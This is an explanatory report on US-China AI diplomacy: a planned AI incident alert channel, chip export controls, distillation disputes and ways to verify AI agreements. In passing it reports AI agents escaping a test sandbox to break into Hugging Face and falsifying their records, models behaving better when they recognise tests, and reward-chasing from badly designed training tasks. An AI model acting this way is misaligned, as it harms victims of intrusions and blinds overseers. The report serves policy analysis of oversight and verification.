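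At the summit, the two governments nevertheless agreed to set up the channel. They also promised to work faster on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that the governments created a Super Intelligence Dialogue and planned to hold its next exchange by November.

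On 26 September, just after the summit, Trump told reporters that he "would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His remarks conflict less with his government's agreement than they seem to, because a warning channel does not slow any American company or give China access to its models.

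Trump became more receptive to joint safeguards in November. Bessent said on the 10th that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on the 19th, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump then told Fox News they both supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable ones. These remarks are probably the support for joint safeguards that WRAK mentioned in its summary of Fitzpatrick's interview.

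Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Before the meeting, he had told the assembled leaders that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. He may distinguish a bargain with Xi from United Nations rules, which would fit what his science adviser told the Security Council in September.

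Bessent announced the most specific result the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the article does not mention a military agreement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

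### How an alert would work

The two governments have told the public very little about the channel. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that they had not publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The July break-in at Hugging Face gives some idea of what the channel would need.

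Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a power company in Guangdong instead. A warning would have to pass through several hands:

1. OpenAI notices that its agents have left their test and traces where they went.
2. It tells the US government.
3. An American official decides that the incident is serious enough to report.
4. The official reaches a Chinese counterpart who is on duty and has the authority to act.
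5. The counterpart warns the power company, which blocks the intruders.

Most of the delay would probably come before the American official called. OpenAI took days to discover that its own test had caused the July attack. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering most critical safety incidents to report them, and the reports go to the state, not to the federal officials who would run the channel. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have given network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, or one hour for critical infrastructure. Beijing might therefore learn of a similar accident sooner than Washington, though it could still decide not to disclose it.

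The victim may also notice the attack first, as Hugging Face did. The channel would then have to carry questions as well as warnings, so that officials in Beijing could ask whether the intruder was American and whether anyone had ordered the attack. A quick reply would help, even if it was "we don't know yet", because they could take silence as a sign of guilt.

A first warning could be short. It would need to identify the computers the attack was coming from, describe how to recognise it, say whether the developer had stopped it, and state that the government had not ordered it. It would not need to name the model or describe its other capabilities. An honest warning would still reveal that an American lab had lost control of its agents, which neither the lab nor the White House would want to admit to a rival.

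Information about software flaws would be harder to share. Telling China about a previously unknown flaw, like the one OpenAI's agents used in July, would help Chinese defenders, but Chinese hackers could use the flaw against anyone who had not yet installed a fix. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and American officials worry that Chinese spies see those reports. The United States also keeps some flaws secret for its own spying. Both governments would probably withhold technical details until a fix was available, which would make the warning less useful.

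The two sides would also need a common threshold for warnings. "National security event" is a high one, and it might exclude the July break-in, since Hugging Face is a private company. The OpenAI agent's access to the Australian health database is harder to classify because it involved a government system but perhaps little damage. With a threshold that high, the channel might go unused for years. A lower one would produce more warnings but would require each government to admit more failures.

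### What members of Congress asked for

Democrats in Congress sent or circulated three letters in the ten days before the summit. The Problem Solvers Caucus letter that Fitzpatrick signed was the bipartisan one.

| | Ansari | Meeks, Bera and Jacobs | Van Hollen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | Reported 14 September | 18 September | 23 September |
| **Signers** | House Democrats | 29 House Democrats | 17 Democratic senators |
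| **Sent to** | Trump | Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Bessent | Trump |
| **Main request** | A global framework for AI | A sustained US-China dialogue | A formal US-China agreement |

Yassamin Ansari of Arizona made the broadest of the three requests. According to *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026), she wanted the administration to lead "a coordinated international effort" to set global rules. Her request is the closest to Fitzpatrick's language on television and the furthest from anything Trump has accepted.

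In a letter, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, senior Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked for more practical steps. They wanted shared safety standards, "red lines" that neither country would allow AI to cross, a standing crisis channel, talks between the two countries' AI researchers, and action on the spread of advanced AI to third parties (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). Ansari signed this letter too, so she evidently saw talks with China as compatible with a global framework.

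The senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, made the most substantive proposals. They called for common standards for developing and testing frontier models, human control of autonomous systems, and technical checks that each side was complying, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that the pause was only a proposal and that the senators did not want stronger American safeguards to wait for a deal.

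Of these requests, the governments have most clearly accepted the crisis channel. The letters probably had little influence on that, since the administration was already preparing AI talks and Bessent made his proposal only two days after the House Democrats wrote. The exchange on testing that he described in November would be a small step towards common standards. Neither government has announced red lines, a pause or a way to check compliance.

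IANS also reported that the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was urging Trump to tighten restrictions on China's access to chips. A senator can consistently want both those restrictions and an agreement on AI safeguards, but Chinese officials see them as part of the same subject.

### What China wants

China has set out its position in a series of documents since 2023. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. The initiative supports testing AI according to its level of risk, keeping it under human control, and holding discussions at the United Nations about an international institution. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies or one-sided measures to disrupt supply chains. It does not name the United States, but Washington had imposed its first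 controls on AI chips a year earlier.

At an event in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed the world AI cooperation organisation. The plan combines safety standards with shared computing infrastructure, open-source software and help for developing countries. By July 2026 China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing has also been courting other countries with its open models.

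China gains influence as well as safety by offering other countries access to AI. Its support for open models conflicts with the House Democrats' request to control the spread of advanced AI.

China has strict domestic rules on AI, but they address a different problem from the one that worries Fitzpatrick. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks for companies to check, using at least 2,000 test questions. The risks include discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and content that threatens state power, but not an agent escaping from a test. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company has not offered to the public, so China's rules would not have covered OpenAI's July test even if it had taken place in Shanghai.

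Chinese officials know about the danger. In 2024 a national standards committee warned in an AI safety framework that future systems could acquire outside resources, copy themselves and try to take control from people. The framework is nonbinding guidance, but it shows that loss of control was an official concern in Beijing two years before the break-in. That makes it less likely that Xi's remarks about human control are only for foreign audiences.

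Once China decides on a rule, it has the administrative power to enforce it on its companies quickly, but outsiders might not be able to tell whether it is doing so. The 17 senators were unsure how consistently China applied its existing testing rules.

### Chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, mainly to hold back China's military. Trump loosened the policy in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share of the revenue. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened it. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing the chips.

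Supporters of the controls argue that a longer American lead leaves more time for caution. Bessent told CNBC that American labs have to stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, which he thought were many years behind.

His remark about orders also supports the other side, because it suggests that the controls are pushing China to replace American chips. Some Republicans also criticize the policy, including Mitt Romney, the party's 2012 presidential candidate. Within the administration, Bessent had earlier voiced disagreement with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the restrictions.

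Smuggling also weakens the controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. This wide range leaves China's total computing power uncertain, which would make any limit on training compute harder to negotiate.

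The two governments seem able to keep modest safety measures separate from their chip dispute. China agreed to the alert channel in September even though the Americans had kept export controls out of the talks, and Xi received Trump warmly three days after the November restrictions. A limit on AI development would be different, because China would be accepting a cap while the United States was denying it hardware.

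### The Huang affair

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a Chinese national. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, and Trump claimed credit, NPR reported that month. Citing input from the US government, the board said his return posed no risk to national security.

Huang disputes the allegation that the other person has ties to Chinese intelligence, and no public evidence has settled it. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he apologised for falling short of company standards. He also said he now believed that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. It also reported that lawmakers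 planned to continue investigating.

Fitzpatrick had asked for "transparency and disclosure" about Huang's return four days before the hearing. The request is reasonable whether or not the allegation is true, because Nvidia makes money selling chips and Washington depends partly on the company to notice suspicious buyers. The affair hasn't visibly damaged the AI talks, and Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss it in Shenzhen.

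### Distillation

Distillation means training a model to give answers similar to those a stronger model gave to a large number of questions. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using distillation to build competing products.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. American companies also complain that the resulting products have fewer safety guardrails, according to Bloomberg.

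Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. The technique is standard, but that doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. The American case also has a weakness, since breaking a company's terms of service is not necessarily a crime.

It is unclear how much distillation has helped China. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the American lead depends partly on how well American companies can stop others from distilling their models, and slowing the leading models would also slow the models trained on them. Chinese developers would then gain less from an American slowdown than people usually assume.

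The dispute most harms cooperation on testing. Testers need to know how to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, and a company that believes a rival is copying its product won't want to share those methods. Beijing also fears losing technology. In April it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion takeover of Manus, a company known for its AI agents, Bloomberg reported.

### Military rivalry

The military understanding that Bessent described could restrict a great deal or very little. In the same interview he said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being. Taken literally, the first would rule out existing weapons, such as the guns on American warships that can fire at incoming missiles automatically because a sailor might react too slowly. The second would change almost nothing, since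 neither country is known to let software start a war.

China has also favoured narrow wording. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, indiscriminate, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, and able to learn beyond what people expected. A drone that could be switched off would not fit that description. The two governments could therefore agree that AI should not make military decisions and still build nearly everything they had planned.

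Taiwan is the most likely cause of a crisis between the two countries, and Xi raised it in Shenzhen too. China claims the island, and the United States sells it weapons. Beijing has repeatedly cut off communications to show its anger in disputes with the United States. It cancelled several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then the House speaker, visited Taiwan, and suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over arms sales. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China could also stop answering an AI alert channel during a crisis, when officials would be most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

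### Can rivals agree on narrow dangers?

The United States and China have already made one AI agreement that both governments acknowledged. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required little of either country, because neither wanted to give that decision to a computer, and it included no way to check compliance. Still, it ruled out a step that one side might later have felt pressure to take for fear that the other was taking it.

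The Cold War provides better examples of agreements that changed what governments did. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow the next year. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems. A year later they agreed on rules to stop their warships from harassing each other, and their navies kept meeting under that agreement even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

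The two superpowers made these agreements while pointing thousands of nuclear weapons at each other. An accidental war would have hurt both, and neither could gain much by hiding an accident that threatened to start one, so they did not need trust or shared values. Bessent's proposal closely resembles the 1971 agreement. One difference is that governments owned the nuclear weapons, while private companies run most frontier models, so each government would depend on its companies to report honestly.

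Sceptics also have strong examples. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. In both cases a government could gain something valuable by cheating, and the other side had no agreed way to inspect.

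China could also use talks to gain time. It is behind in advanced chips, so a mutual pause would give its chipmakers a chance to catch up while the leading American labs paused. Even without a pause, Beijing could offer safety cooperation in the hope of looser export controls. Trump expressed the same worry when he said a leader shouldn't "open it up", and it is a good argument against an unchecked pause or sharing models.

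That argument is much weaker against the alert channel. If China failed to report an accident, the United States would know no less than it does today. China would gain no computing power from an American warning, and American officials could leave out the model's details. The main risks are that officials would treat silence as proof that nothing had happened, or that a government would describe a deliberate attack as an accident. But a government could tell that lie without a channel, and having one would require it to answer follow-up questions.

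Some AI tests are safer to share than others. The United States and China could safely compare how they check whether an AI agent stays inside its sandbox, since each benefits if the other's agents do. Tests for biological weapons are riskier to share, because a good test partly describes what a weapon-maker would need to know. The two governments could start with a list of dangers to test for and keep the test questions secret.

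A narrow agreement could also make a broader one easier by giving officials on both sides practice in handling incidents together. But the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons led to nothing larger for almost two years, and the two governments would learn very little from a channel that nobody uses. The operators of the link between Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour. American and Chinese officials could similarly rehearse their response to an imaginary runaway AI agent, which would show whether anyone answers, how long a warning takes to reach a victim, and what each side is willing to say.

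## How could an international agreement be checked?

A government that signs an AI agreement will want to verify that the other side keeps it. The planned US-China alert channel needs little verification, but a rule that slows AI development needs a lot, because each side could gain by secretly breaking the rule.

A promise to be careful can be checked only once it is turned into a claim about something measurable, such as how many chips a building holds. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn AI policies into such claims. The twelve-person team, which includes Chinese scholars, writes that the methods for checking these claims vary in maturity, and that finding methods both countries would accept needs more research and testing.

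An inspector would need very different evidence to check each of four possible rules: a duty to share incident reports, a duty to test models, a cap on training compute and a cap on capability.

### Incident reports and tests

An inspector would check a country's incident reports by comparing them with what happened. Victims supply some of the evidence, as Hugging Face did in July. But when an agent leaves its sandbox and stays inside its developer's network, the only evidence may be in the developer's records.

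The inspector could read a random sample of those records. If one agent run in 100 contains a serious incident, a sample of 300 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in July joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a sample of 300 would very probably have included some of them. If only one run in 10,000 contains an incident, the inspector needs about 30,000 runs for the same 95% chance and would have to use AI to read them. Sampling also depends on accurate records, and some of July's agents falsified theirs.

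Under a testing rule, the inspector has to establish that the company ran the agreed tests, reported the results honestly, and released the same model it tested. The last is the easiest to check. A computer can reduce a model's file to a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes if even one number in the file changes. The inspector records the hash on the day of the test and later compares it with the hash of the model in use. But companies update their models often, and every update changes the hash, so the rule would have to specify which updates require a new test.

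It is harder to know whether test results are meaningful, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Citing data that Anthropic published, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Fable 5.2, the most capable of four recent Claude models, scored highest for this kind of awareness. A rule requiring tests before release would also not cover models that a company uses only internally.

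Evaluators who work inside the lab could help with both problems, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both now promised to admit some. Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That is plausible within one country, but checks between rival countries would mean showing a company's most valuable secrets to the other side's experts or to a neutral body that both sides trust.

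### How many chips does a large training run need?

A cap on training compute looks easier to inspect, because training a frontier model takes a lot of hardware. The basic formula is:

operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. For a run of 10^26 operations that lasts 100 days, the calculation goes like this:

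1. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds.
2. A chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, about that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, performs 4 × 10^14 a second at 40% utilisation.
3. Over 100 days, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations.
4. Dividing 10^26 by that number gives about 29,000 chips.

An inspector with access to the building can count chips and days, but utilisation depends on software that the company controls. A cautious inspector would assume 100% utilisation, at which the same chips could have performed 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The company can also use fewer chips for longer, since 10,000 chips would finish the run in about 290 days.

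An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, so 29,000 chips need about 40 megawatts, as much as 34,000 average American homes. The electricity supplier would notice, and a satellite could photograph the building, its substation and its cooling equipment. But many ordinary data centres draw as much power. An inspector could find the right building from its electricity use, but couldn't tell from that whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

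The bigger difficulty is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut this requirement about sixfold a year. The next table applies that rate to the 100-day run, assuming the same type of chip throughout.

| Same capability | Operations | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
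| **Today** | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| **After one year** | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 7 MW |
| **After two years** | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 1 MW |

One megawatt is about what a mid-sized hospital uses, and no satellite would pick it out. After five years at the same rate, four chips would be enough. The rate is uncertain and may not last. An earlier study by Ho and others, from 2024, found that the requirement halved about every eight months. At that pace, about 3,600 chips would be needed after two years instead of 800. Even then, a government that wanted to keep a certain capability out of reach would have to keep lowering its cap, and each reduction would bring more harmless projects under the rule.

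The threshold in current American laws may already be too high. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported that outsiders had generally guessed higher. Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single run. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25, which the EU already uses. At Ho's sixfold rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below that threshold too in about fifteen months.

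Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs also use it for experiments, generating training data and the later stages of training. An agreement could therefore cap the total compute a company uses to make its models more capable, however the company divides the work into runs.

The inspector would then need to know what each job was for. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a way to sort them. The proposal allows safety research and serving outside customers, and it ignores work that uses little compute. It errs toward counting harmless activities rather than missing ones that speed up AI progress, because companies would have a reason to relabel their work. The simplest alternative in the paper is to count everything an AI company does. That would be far easier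 to inspect, but a company could no longer spend its remaining compute on safety.

### Finding the chips and seeing what they do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes two tasks for inspectors. They have to account for what the chips in known data centres are doing and make sure that nobody has hidden a data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

A registry would help with both. It would list every advanced chip with its owner and location, starting from the manufacturers' sales records. Few companies make such chips, so new ones would be fairly easy to register. Chips already in use would be harder. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If they were all as fast as an H100, they could do about fifteen runs of 10^26 operations at once.

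Governments could also check that registered chips are where their owners say they are. In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared ways of doing this and favoured a system based on "pings", in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres from the server. They think the system would be affordable, though not cheap, and would produce useful leads for physical inspections. They also warn that it has significant shortcomings, which they think have received too little attention.

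The proposal to ping chips was meant for American export controls rather than a treaty. Under a treaty, China would have to let a foreign or international body ping its chips, and chips made in China would also need to be able to respond. A ping also doesn't show what a chip is computing.

Data-centre inspection is closer to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of jointly monitoring a site's entrances as high, and estimates that it would take less than two years to set up. The monitoring is meant to stop anyone moving chips in or out unnoticed, and existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. The method comes from arms control. From 1988, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock. Data centres also already have cameras inside, though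 a foreign inspector would probably want to install new ones.

A guarded gate keeps the count of chips accurate, but the inspector still needs to know what the chips are doing. Some of the proposed methods get that information from the hardware:

- **Reports from the chips themselves.** Security features built into a chip could make it keep a log of its work for confidential analysis. This could reveal the most, but some existing chips may be too insecure to trust and might need replacing.
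- **Network taps.** These devices intercept the data that chips exchange. Engineers could add them to existing data centres.
- **Analog sensors.** These measure physical signs of activity, such as power use, and do not depend on the chip to report honestly.

Researchers have not yet built some of this equipment, and much of the rest has not been tested against anyone determined to defeat it. A government would also worry that equipment for checking its data centres could be used to spy on them, so both sides would need to be able to examine it.

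Satellite images and electricity records are mature tools that intelligence agencies and energy companies use every day. They can help find large undeclared sites but reveal much less about what is inside, because it is hard to infer a site's chips from its electricity use when it mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones. They would also become less useful as the compute needed for a dangerous model fell.

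People may be the best source of information about a hidden project. A large training run needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom could tell an inspector about it. A whistleblower programme needs credible protection and a safe way to make contact, but no new technology. Protection would be hard to provide in China, where an engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project could be charged with espionage. An American who revealed a classified project would also be in serious trouble. Still, outsiders sometimes expose what inspectors miss. In 2002, an Iranian exile group revealed an undeclared uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

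Most tools for checking what chips do are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert who used AI heavily to write it. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. Governments will be much less willing to sign a treaty that closes ordinary AI services, so there is good reason to fund the tools first.

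### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan for using these methods comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current techniques. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would create a coalition led by the United States and China. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a similar ban and drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

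MIRI's draft would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold. That is more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, but less than outside estimates for GPT-4. Reaching that limit would take about 290 H100 chips running for 100 days. The draft would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a cluster too small to be monitored could not quickly exceed the training limit.

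Countries could get rid of the chips or control how people use them. The draft would control their use, so that services like ChatGPT can keep running on existing models. One method is to limit how fast chips can exchange data with each other or with the rest of the data centre. Training normally spreads one job across many chips that must constantly share results, while answering a user's question takes far fewer chips. This distinction is becoming less clear, though, because modern training includes long periods in which the model generates answers and learns from the good ones.

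Efficiency gains would also threaten this limit. At the sixfold rate, in about two and a half years a run of 10^24 operations would match a run of 10^26 today. The draft therefore also bans some research, including work that would make the agreement harder to verify. This ban is probably the draft's weakest part, because a few people with modest hardware can look for a better algorithm, and inspectors would have very little to count.

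### Why uranium is easier to count

Proposals like MIRI's often use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. But *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda with James McKeon, says that people who write about AI tend to mix up two quite different kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear programmes to make sure that nobody diverts material to make weapons, while in arms control governments check each other's weapons under rules they have negotiated. An AI agreement might need something like both, with inspectors watching companies and the two governments watching each other.

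AI chips resemble nuclear material in some ways. Few companies can make them, they have both peaceful and dangerous uses, and large quantities need large buildings. Quantities of both can be tracked. MIRI's draft would also adopt the round-the-clock cameras that the IAEA already uses routinely.

The comparison with nuclear inspections fails first because the quantity that matters is less stable for AI. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that figure will not change much because it depends on physics. The equivalent threshold for AI could fall by five-sixths in a year. Nuclear activity is also easier to detect, because nuclear material gives off radiation and a nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. The heat from an AI training run does not distinguish it from other uses of a computer.

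Trained models are also harder to count than warheads, because a model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. If inspectors miss a forbidden training run, they may have no reliable way to find every copy of the resulting model later, which is why most proposals concentrate on training.

The nuclear comparison is more useful as a guide to bargaining. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets offered three. They never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. Governments could similarly begin with the AI rules that need the least access, such as a requirement to declare every data centre above a certain size. They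 would have to accept that, as with underground tests, some of the danger would continue out of sight.

Panda and McKeon think politics has limited nuclear verification more than technology has, and expect the same for AI. They want technical work to start before an agreement looks likely, and they propose an exchange between verification experts. A good precedent is the 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Two years later, both countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests. A similar exchange for AI could begin with one volunteer data centre in each country running a harmless job while visiting experts from the other country try to identify it.

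### Perplexity

A cap on capability would avoid the problem of falling compute requirements, because it would apply to a model no matter how little compute its training took. Both sides would have to accept a measure of capability. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested perplexity on behalf of OpenAI.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts two words, giving the first correct word a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/16. Because there are two words, we then take the square root, which is 1/4. Perplexity is 1 divided by that number, or 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

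Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Labs measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing well.

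*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that companies can use perplexity to compare their progress. Perplexity covers a wide range of abilities in one number, and it stays informative after models get nearly everything right on exams. A lab can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it could give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for.

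OpenAI's own figures make the case look strong. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

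*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on company code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. In November, OpenAI already had an unreleased model at 0.732. At the recent pace, the next one would reach 0.70 within about three months, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit.

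### What perplexity misses

Kaplan first objects that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning. The table compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
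| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is stronger. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

A perplexity cap could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models and found that, at a given perplexity, capability rose by about 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. If the result applies to the leading closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, which might still be worthwhile. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to them, especially because a cap would make labs put more effort into everything it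 didn't cover.

The second objection is that labs could manipulate the measure. A lab under a perplexity cap would want its model to look worse than it is. Kaplan points out that the lab would lose little by doing this, because customers don't pay for low perplexity and a lab can make the number worse without harming the final product. To look worse on a broad capability index, a company would have to weaken its product or lie about it, and auditors would be more likely to catch a lie.

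Honest labs would also struggle to compare their scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that models divide text into pieces differently and learn from different data, both of which affect the score. Anthropic published a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2, but this does not mean it predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, because each company used its own data and units. An inspector could correct for how models divide text, as Ivanov did, and test every model on the same secret text. American and Chinese negotiators would then have to agree on how much of that text should be English, Chinese or computer code.

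Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining could make AI less safe by pushing labs towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of tasks in reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. He published results from an automated audit of bad behaviour in four recent models that had the same training after pretraining. Lower scores are better, and the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, while the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. He calls the results preliminary, partly because Fable was also the best at recognising when it was being tested.

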